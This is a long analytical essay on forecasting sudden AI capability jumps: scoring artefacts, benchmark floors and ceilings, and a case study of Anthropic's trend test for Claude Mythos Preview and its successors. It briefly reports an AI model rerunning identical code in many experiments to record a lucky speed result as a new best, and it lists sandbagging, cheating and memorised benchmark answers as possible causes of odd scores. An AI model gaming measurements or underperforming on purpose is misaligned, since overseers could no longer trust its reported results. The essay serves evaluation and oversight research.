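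A high-side trigger set in percentage points can never fire when the forecast is this close to the maximum. On the 500-question test, the conventional cut-off was 12.5 points above the forecast, so with a forecast of 95 percent the model would have to score 107.5 percent. The developer could set the range in log-odds instead. A forecast error of 6 points at 50 percent equals 0.24 in log-odds. If the error in log-odds is the same for a forecast of 95 percent, the 95 percent range around that forecast runs from about 91 to 97 percent, and a score of 98 percent counts as a surprise.

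But that score is only about four answers out of 500 from the upper limit, so a few mistakes in the answer key could decide whether a review takes place. Faulty questions can also lower the ceiling, perhaps to about 84 percent on SWE-bench Verified. If so, the best score of 80.9 percent would mean solving more than 96 percent of the sound problems, and the benchmark may have been close to saturation even though the score seemed to leave plenty of room. However, models that remembered published solutions may have passed some of the faulty tests too.

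### Too few long tasks

The best remedy for a saturated test is a harder test, but hard tests are scarce in 2026. METR's suite contains 228 tasks, and only 5 take a person 16 hours or more. Its recent estimates for the strongest models are therefore lower bounds. Anthropic's capability index has a similar shortage of hard benchmarks.

Testers learn very little from five tasks. A model that can do half of all tasks of this length has a 19 percent chance of solving at least four of the five. Even if a model solves all five, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate on such tasks is above 55 percent, and they learn nothing about tasks that take a month.

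A lower bound can also fail to show whether a forecast was right. Suppose a developer registers a time horizon of 20 hours, with a tolerance range of 12 to 35, and the evaluators report "at least 16 hours". The true value could be 18 hours, which is within the range, or 200, which would be an unexpected jump. If the developer had registered a range of 6 to 12 hours, the same report would show that the result was above the range. Before registering a forecast, a developer should therefore check that the test can measure results well above the tolerance range.

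Longer tasks are expensive to create, partly because someone has to measure how long they take. Timing three experts on a single 40-hour task requires 120 hours of skilled work.

### Near the bottom of the scale

At the other extreme, a model's success rate can rise tenfold, from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 1,000, without anyone noticing. On a test of 400 tasks with one attempt at each, a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 67 percent chance of scoring zero. Testers need far more attempts to detect progress at this level.

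| Aim, at a success rate of one in 1,000 | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| One success on average | 1,000 |
| A 95 percent chance of at least one success | 3,000 |
| An 80 percent chance of noticing a doubling from a known rate | About 10,000 |
| A standard error of a tenth of the success rate | 100,000 |

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method that uses few attempts on easy questions and leaves more for hard ones. Testers sample answers to each question until the model has passed *r* times, usually once or twice, then divide *r* by the number of attempts *K* to estimate the success rate. They give up after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000. The researchers found small models with success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and these rates rose steadily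 as the models grew.

If sampling stops as soon as a model gets its *r*th pass, on attempt *K*, the estimated pass rate *r*/*K* is too high on average. When the true rate is one in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven times the true rate if *r* is 1 and twice the true rate if *r* is 2. A forecaster who averages over many questions can avoid this bias by requiring at least two passes and using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) instead.

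Hu and colleagues tested the method by training two series of models on different mixtures of data. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one version of the forecast by fitting a single curve to each benchmark's average, and another by fitting a separate curve to each question. The formula was essentially the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, with model size in place of compute.

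| Benchmark | Actual rate | One curve for the benchmark | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first HumanEval result, where the forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the actual value. On Emoji Movie, the same method was off by 19 percent, which is still very good for an ability that conventional tests would barely detect. But the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the fit, and a developer would want to forecast much further ahead.

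PassUntil also needs a test on which guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25 percent, and detecting a rise to 25.1 percent would take about 1.5 million independent answers. The method is also too expensive for many practical tasks. The budget for the Larch software test allows up to $20 per attempt, so 3,000 attempts at a single task could cost $60,000.

### Jumps caused by the scoring

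The dispute over sudden jumps in scores began in earnest with Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP.

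The Word in Context test is another example of how flat scores can mislead forecasters. In this test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without any such change.

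Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of scoring rule produces most such jumps. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect result is:

P(all correct) = p^L

For a task with 20 steps, steady progress on the individual steps looks like a sudden jump in completed tasks.

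| Accuracy on each step | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

The researchers tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance under the exact-match rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability.

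This suggests that a developer should forecast the accuracy of each step and calculate the rate of complete success from it. But the calculation magnifies errors. If the developer expects 98 percent accuracy on each step, give or take one point, the forecast for the whole task runs from 54 to 82 percent. A smooth measure helps explain the jump, but the forecast may still be wide.

The average over steps can also mislead. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time at each of 19 steps and 10 percent of the time at the remaining step has an average accuracy of 94.5 percent. The formula would predict that it completes 32 percent of tasks, but it would actually complete 8 percent. Testers should therefore measure each step separately, starting the model with the earlier steps already completed correctly.

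### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to forecast

A year later, several of the same researchers found that smoother scoring does not solve the problem for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely results on each question followed training compute.

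On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. The next step in scoring, dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed answers, reduced that share to about 40 percent. Converting the result to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the relationship further.

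Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on how it distributes probability among the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives 0.5 to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who predicted the 0.4 exactly would therefore still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

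These effects also don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. The researchers found that using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, didn't restore the lost relationship, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The Brier score had made apparent jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, so a curve can look smooth and still be hard to forecast.

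This may partly explain why AI2's ladder was off by about 10 points on ARC-Challenge, since its main method predicted only the loss on correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to each wrong option of every question. This might work because the probabilities on right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

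### When only complete success counts

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, accepts that some jumps depend on the scoring rule but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he imagines a user asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38. He thinks a smoother measure is valuable if it helps predict the result that people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. PassUntil and the later forecasts from small models provide some evidence of this, at least for certain tests.

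The same argument applies to harm. A hacker whose attack needs 20 steps gains no access by completing 19 of them. Even if a model's accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 90 to 98 percent, the number of successful attacks rises more than fivefold, and reviewers can't dismiss that increase as an artefact of scoring.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a sudden jump in scores to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The essay argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, resemble the hurdle because one mistake can ruin everything after it. It adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into predictable parts until a model has solved it. A developer therefore can't register step-by-step forecasts for an attack that nobody has worked out yet.

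A model that completes 19 of 20 steps can still be dangerous, because a skilled attacker may be able to do the one step it gets wrong. Testers therefore need to know who would use the model before they decide which score matters.

### Jumps that smoother scoring leaves in place

Some sudden improvements do not depend on a strict scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, as their pre-training loss falls. Accuracy began to improve only after the loss dropped below a certain threshold. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score also began to improve only past a threshold, although both can change gradually. Developers can forecast loss quite closely, so knowing such a threshold would be useful to them, but it is difficult to find before any model has crossed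 it. Snell and colleagues tried to do this by fine-tuning.

A model may also lack the capacity for a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not let a network with too few layers solve it. But the problem is artificial, and it is uncertain how often having too few layers limits large models, particularly when they can write out intermediate steps.

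Using PassUntil, Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required picking up unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, success rates grew faster than their standard formula predicted, so anyone using it to forecast a larger model's score would have guessed too low. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

They also proved that a chain of steps can't explain this acceleration. If success at every step follows the formula, success at the whole task slows down relative to the formula, because the hardest step eventually determines how fast it improves. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. Their evidence is slight, since each task had only 20 questions and the explanation rests on how well a curve fits.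 If they are right, though, a developer could fit the small models' results perfectly and still miss the mechanism that takes over in the large one.

### Jumps that depend on luck

One training run can also produce a jump when another with the same recipe does not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting values and the order of their data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that could do it and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

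A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore get either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seed. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the strict scoring did not cause them.

They looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Training such models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and resumed training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the copies with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other matched or beat random guessing. All the copies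 with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. The overall training loss showed no such split, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no warning.

These are small or partly rebuilt models, and the results don't establish that leading models split in the same way. If they do, a single prediction interval would misrepresent the likely scores. Suppose a new skill has a 30 percent chance of developing, and a model scores about 70 percent with it and 10 percent without it. The expected score is 28 percent, which hardly any run would produce. The developer should instead register two ranges, such as 62 to 78 percent and 5 to 15 percent, with the probability of each.

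Heineman and colleagues estimated variation between runs by testing the last checkpoints of a single run. That would probably not help here, because all those checkpoints would belong to the same cluster. The developer would have to repeat the small runs with different seeds. Even then, if one run in ten acquires the skill, there is a 59 percent chance that none of five repetitions will.

### An early warning in very small models

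A developer that can't predict before training whether a skill will appear may still be able to forecast it during the run. In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried this with a skill called induction. When a word or symbol reappears, a model with this skill predicts that whatever followed it before will follow it again. Earlier research had found that a simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous symbol, forms before induction does.

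Howe trained 30 tiny models with the same settings but different random seeds. The simpler mechanism reached a fixed strength about 975 steps before induction appeared, a lead of roughly 15 percent of the training run. The models formed this mechanism in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected induction as it appeared.

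To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The first warning rule raised no alarms on these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful for a reason other than induction, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, raised no false alarms in 33 such runs across the experiments. With only 33 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9 percent.

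The forecast also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the skill's appearance. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, predicting that the skill would appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came. This rule worked on all five runs of a new registered test.

Very little of this carries over to frontier models. The experiments cover one skill in two-layer networks, mostly trained on invented languages with a single consumer graphics card. The method requires someone to know which mechanism comes before the skill, and nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. A frontier developer also trains one large model at a time and has no blocked runs for counting false alarms. Howe writes that use on frontier models is not established. The predictions were registered as dated entries in Howe's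 own public code repository, not in an independent registry.

Even if the method worked at full scale, it would only forecast when a skill will appear in a run already under way. A developer could use it to revise a forecast at a checkpoint, but not to make the original forecast before training.

### Registering two measures

A developer can guard against many of these problems by registering two forecasts for each important test. One is for a smooth measure, such as the accuracy of individual steps, the probability of the correct answer, or the success rate over thousands of attempts. The other is for the outcome people care about, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The developer should also register the formula that converts one into the other. Otherwise, it could explain away an awkward outcome by picking whichever smooth measure stayed on trend.

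Suppose a company called Larch has a hacking test in which each attack takes 20 steps. It forecasts that its next model, Larch 2, will have 90 percent accuracy on each step, with a range of 87 to 93 percent. If errors are independent, this implies that the model will complete 12 percent of attacks, with a range of 6 to 23 percent. Larch 2 gets 93 percent of steps right but completes 40 percent of attacks.

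The smooth measure is just within its forecast range, but the outcome is far above its own. The reviewers find no cheating or leaked solutions. They find that the model now checks its work and fixes its mistakes on most attempts, so its remaining errors are concentrated in a few attempts. The formula assumed that errors were spread evenly. This is a capability jump because the company accurately forecast the model's performance on the average step but not how often it would finish the job.

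Other combinations call for different explanations. The table gives the most likely ones, in the order in which reviewers might check them.

| Smooth measure | Outcome | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within range | Within range | The forecast held | No review |
| Above | Above | The model is better than the recipe implied | Test related dangerous abilities |
| Above | Within range | The outcome test is near its floor or ceiling | Add tasks of suitable difficulty; expect a possible jump in the next model |
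| Within range | Above | Leaked answers, cheating or a faulty conversion formula | Read the successful attempts; if they are genuine, treat the result as a capability jump |
| Below | Above | Leaked answers, cheating, or a method that bypasses the measured steps | As above, and replace the smooth measure if the model has a new method |
| Within range or above | Below | Wrong answer format, one step that blocks the rest, weak elicitation or sandbagging | Test each step separately, then try fine-tuning |
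| Below | Within range | An outcome test too coarse to show the shortfall, or two errors that cancel out | Refit the conversion formula |
| Below | Below | A fault in training or in the test setup | Check the final loss and retest the previous model |

The third combination is the easiest to ignore, since the model can't yet do anything new. If accuracy on each step had been 80 percent instead of the expected 70 percent, the rate of complete attacks would have been about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and a test with 40 attempts would probably have shown no complete attacks in either case. But a model with 90 percent accuracy on each step would complete 12 percent of attacks. The company should test again before it scales up, because the outcome measure may stay near zero until the next model can already carry out the attack.

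Using two measures also creates two chances of a false alarm, so the company should split its permitted false-alarm rate between them. If the measures disagree, for whatever reason, the company should base its safeguards on the outcome, provided that the successes are genuine. In the Larch example, it should prepare for a model that completes 40 percent of the attacks, even though the model's accuracy on individual steps was within the forecast range.

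## A trend test in use: Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's capability index

A developer that registered no forecast can still compare a finished model with the trend set by its earlier models. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test, which is the closest any leading developer has publicly come to checking for a capability jump.

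Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses a threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic used to rule this out by testing models on a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly be transforming research. Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well on the tasks that the results could no longer rule it out.

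The trend test has a similar purpose. Anthropic reasons that if its models are improving no faster than before, AI can't have doubled the pace of improvement. If they are improving faster, someone has to find out why. The reasoning has a gap, because AI could be speeding up research while something else, such as growth in computing power, slows down, keeping the overall pace on trend.

### From hundreds of benchmarks to one ratio

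Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with the public index's scores.

For each of its own models, the company takes the settings that give the highest score. It keeps only the models that raised its previous best, then picks one of them as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it:

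slope ratio = late slope / early slope

A ratio of 2 means the models improved twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump, gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios, in index points per year.

| Breakpoint | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio | Models in the late segment |
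|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |

The highest ratio therefore comes from a late segment with two models. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the late segment cannot show how much of its slope is noise.

The ratio is also very sensitive to dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The essay reads their scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if the company had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32. (The fitted slope of 67.4 implies a gain of 11 points, so the reading may be off, or the fitted line may start below Opus 4.6.)

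### What the error bars leave out

Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95 percent of the results. The bars show how much a model's score depends on the choice of benchmarks. They are wide for Mythos Preview because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well.

They do not show how far an ordinary model falls from the trend. A model could score almost the same on every selection of benchmarks and still lie three points above the line, because a training run went unusually well or the company released it early. To judge whether Mythos Preview was a surprise, a reviewer needs to know how widely the earlier models scattered around their line.

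The bars may understate the effect of benchmark choice. Any two selections of 80 percent share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than those of two independent selections would. For a simple average, if no selection repeats a benchmark, the spread of such refits is half the ordinary standard error. If the index behaves similarly and Anthropic didn't correct for this, the bars should be about twice as wide. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty.

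The company also left out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the upward bend would disappear. It concluded that the bend was present but that its size varied significantly with the data and method.

Anthropic also checked for false alarms by refitting the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. Scores on the index change as data accumulates, so a model that looks ordinary today might have looked like a sharp break when it was new. If every new model had looked like a break at first, Mythos Preview's departure from the trend would mean little.

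This *walk-forward* check is a good idea, and any developer with a trend test could copy it. But Anthropic describes it without listing the ratios for the earlier dates, and there are few dates to check. Eight models had set company records before Mythos Preview, and calculating a ratio takes at least three models, which leaves six dates. Even if none of the six produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 percent.

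### Five months above the line

Anthropic published a more useful comparison nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A reader's comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the passage. Anthropic fitted one line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and this line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above. Dividing by the slope converts these distances into time:

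months ahead = 12 × points above the line / points per year

Mythos Preview was about 5 months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 was about 1 month ahead. This measure is more robust than the slope ratio because it doesn't divide by the short gap between two releases. Announcing Mythos Preview a month later would have reduced its lead over the trend by about a fifth, and the late slope by about a third.

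Whether 5.8 points counts as a surprise depends on how widely the models scatter around the fitted line. With eight evenly spaced models, the prediction interval for a new point extends about 3.1 times that scatter in each direction.

| Scatter around the line | 95 percent range for the next model | Range in months | Is +5.8 a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ±3.1 points | ±2.7 | Yes |
| 1.5 points | ±4.7 | ±4.1 | Yes |
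| 2 points | ±6.2 | ±5.5 | No |
| 3 points | ±9.3 | ±8.2 | No |

The threshold is a scatter of about 1.9 points, or seven weeks of normal progress. Anthropic writes that the historical trend has been steady enough for a meaningful departure to be detectable. This suggests that the scatter is below 1.9 points, but Anthropic doesn't report its size with the comparison.

The shortage of hard benchmarks also makes Mythos Preview's score less certain than earlier models' scores. If that uncertainty added 2 points of standard error to a scatter of 1 point, the range would widen from ±3.1 to about ±5.8, and Mythos Preview would be exactly at its edge.

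That allowance is probably too generous, because changing the benchmarks tends to move all recent models' scores together. In May, Anthropic recalculated a few scores using only 11 evaluations. Mythos Preview scored 158.3, nearly 3 points below its April score, and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. The gap between them was 4.2 points, almost the same as the 4.5 points implied by the April figures. Mythos Preview was therefore probably a surprise relative to Anthropic's own trend, though a smaller one than a ratio of 4.3 suggests.

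### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI-driven research had not doubled its pace of progress.

The most direct argument is that people made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive research information but told outside reviewers more. Readers have to take much of this on trust, and researchers are not neutral when asked how much credit they and their tools each deserve. The claim also covers only the gains that Anthropic could identify.

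Opus 4.7 came from the same company at almost the same time as Mythos Preview, yet it was close to the old trend. A general advance might have been expected to benefit both models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, infers that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models, and a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that its training took about 10^27 FLOP. That would be close to the industry's compute trend but might still be a leap for Anthropic. A larger model would explain the bend without any contribution from AI, and would be consistent with Opus 4.7 staying near the old trend, but the size and the compute are speculation.

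Anthropic's argument about timing is stronger. A bend in the trend line up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced Mythos Preview. If AI sped up that work, earlier models were responsible, and any speedup from Mythos Preview itself will appear only in its successors. The logic is sound, but it makes the index a poor safeguard, because the model responsible for a bend may have been in use for months by the time the bend appears.

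The company also argues that faster workers don't produce equally fast progress. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic calculates that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times as large a boost. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold boost would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. To compare the two estimates, suppose that progress grows as a fixed power *e* of productivity:

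progress multiplier = productivity multiplier^e

| Estimate | Implied *e* | Effect of a fourfold boost | Boost needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3 times | About 40 times |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75 times | About 5.6 times |

The threshold is far away if Anthropic's estimate is right, but a slightly better model could reach it if Greenblatt's is. Nobody has measured *e* well enough to choose between the two estimates.

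The fourfold figure is also weak. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it came from an informal poll on the company's messaging system, with 130 responses from people who chose to take part. They picked from fixed options, and the example in the question may have influenced them. The poll also compared Mythos Preview with no AI, but Anthropic already had some of that boost when it built the later models on the old trend line.

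Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones. Reliably carrying out other people's plans can also speed up research a good deal, even if the model discovers nothing by itself.

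Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, rather than on these arguments. From that experience, it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model reran identical code in a large share of about 160 experiments to get a lucky speed measurement that it could record as a new best. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

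### Other baselines, other verdicts

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis written about four weeks after the announcement, puts the model 5 to 7 months ahead on Anthropic's index but only 1 to 2 months ahead of the whole industry on the public index. It estimates a public index score of 160.35, using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmarks Anthropic had reported. That score is about one month ahead of the industry trend, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead.

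The two baselines differ partly because Anthropic was behind the industry line before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index. The analysis implies that the industry line rises by about 1.2 points a month, which would put Opus 4.6 a little over a month behind the line in February and Mythos Preview a month ahead of it in April. The choice of tests also mattered. Mythos Preview scored about 5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public index and 8 points higher on Anthropic's, so it improved more on the benchmarks that Anthropic uses internally.

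The public estimate includes Mythos Preview's doubtful score of 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests should limit a model that solves the problems legitimately to about 84 percent, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the problems that OpenAI had found to be faulty. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model may have memorised solutions, while Anthropic maintains that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. Replacing this benchmark with the more reliable SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few others, raised the estimate to 2 months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

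The technology writer Ramez Naam also tried to convert the result to the public scale, and his estimate made the jump look less impressive too. He had a Claude model do it, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that the conversion contains at least one score that doesn't match the public figure, so his estimate adds little to the other one.

The choice of date also affects the result on the public index. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models from their general release, but Mythos Preview had none, so it uses the day Anthropic published the system card. If Anthropic had waited two months and released the model to everyone, Mythos Preview would have been about 3.5 points above Anthropic's line instead of 5.8, or 3 months ahead instead of 5.

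Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend in hacking changed within weeks. *How good is Mythos?* combined results from AISI, Microsoft and a public benchmark called CyberGym, and found that the model was less than a month ahead, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built an index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the model 7 months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a close rival on the earlier tests, was about 3 months ahead.

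Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement to testers using different versions of the model. Some had evaluated an early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. In AISI's first published tests, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed a harder simulation called Cooling Tower. The April version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

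Several older benchmarks had also hidden part of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both models scored close to the maximum on them. The difference became clear only when harder benchmarks appeared. A reviewer would have recorded no jump in hacking capability if they had finished in early May, but a large one if they had waited until June.

| Baseline | Months ahead of trend | Range |
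|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier models | About 5 | None given |
| Public index, all developers | About 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Public index with some benchmarks replaced or added | About 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Hacking tests available in early May | 0.75 | Up to 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, June | About 7 | 3 to 13 |

The 7-month figure applies mainly to writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a known flaw in software. Epoch AI saw less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but companies were also spending far more to look for them, helped by up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, one of the most thoroughly checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw.

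These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's own trend, slightly ahead of the industry in general ability, and far ahead in one dangerous skill.

### The test in later system cards

Anthropic has repeated the comparison for several newer models. In May it scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 did not beat the company's highest score, so the slope ratios did not change.

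In July, Anthropic reported scores of 162.1 for Opus 5 (95% interval: 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 for Mythos 5 (95% interval: 157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and didn't interpret it as a further acceleration.

Anthropic's timing argument left open whether Mythos Preview would speed up the development of its successors, and the July scores provide some evidence. If the best score was about 161 in April, the old trend would have raised it to about 165 by July, and twice that pace would have raised it to about 169. The highest July score was 162.1, and 169 is outside its interval. These numbers fit a single jump followed by slower progress better than a lasting acceleration. The comparison is rough, because the April score comes from a chart and Anthropic refits the whole index for every report. New models also take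 months to develop, so some of Mythos Preview's influence may not have been visible by July.

Anthropic's slope ratio also depends on a loose rule, which excludes models that don't raise the company's best score. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured, but by less than a point, so Anthropic treated it as statistically tied with Mythos 5 and left it out. Including it would probably have lowered the late slope, since it came months after Mythos Preview and scored only slightly higher. Leaving it out is defensible, but a rule written in advance would have specified how large a gain counts as a new record.

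The index became harder to interpret in August, when Anthropic published a risk report covering an internal system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or little more than a month of progress, and Anthropic reported no jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Model 2 did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects the company built it for internal use without polishing its general skills. If so, the index understated progress in the field the trend test was meant to monitor.

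Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, again found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of pace. The dispute sharpened when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that the new model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate rules out confidence in that conclusion, although the estimate was for a later internal model.

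A factor of 1.9 is so close to 2 that the decision depends on how each side defines and measures the pace of research. The index can't settle that directly. But if METR is right and other sources of progress hold steady, Anthropic's next few models should score well above the old trend line, and a company could register that prediction now to test the claim.

### How far this was from a registered forecast

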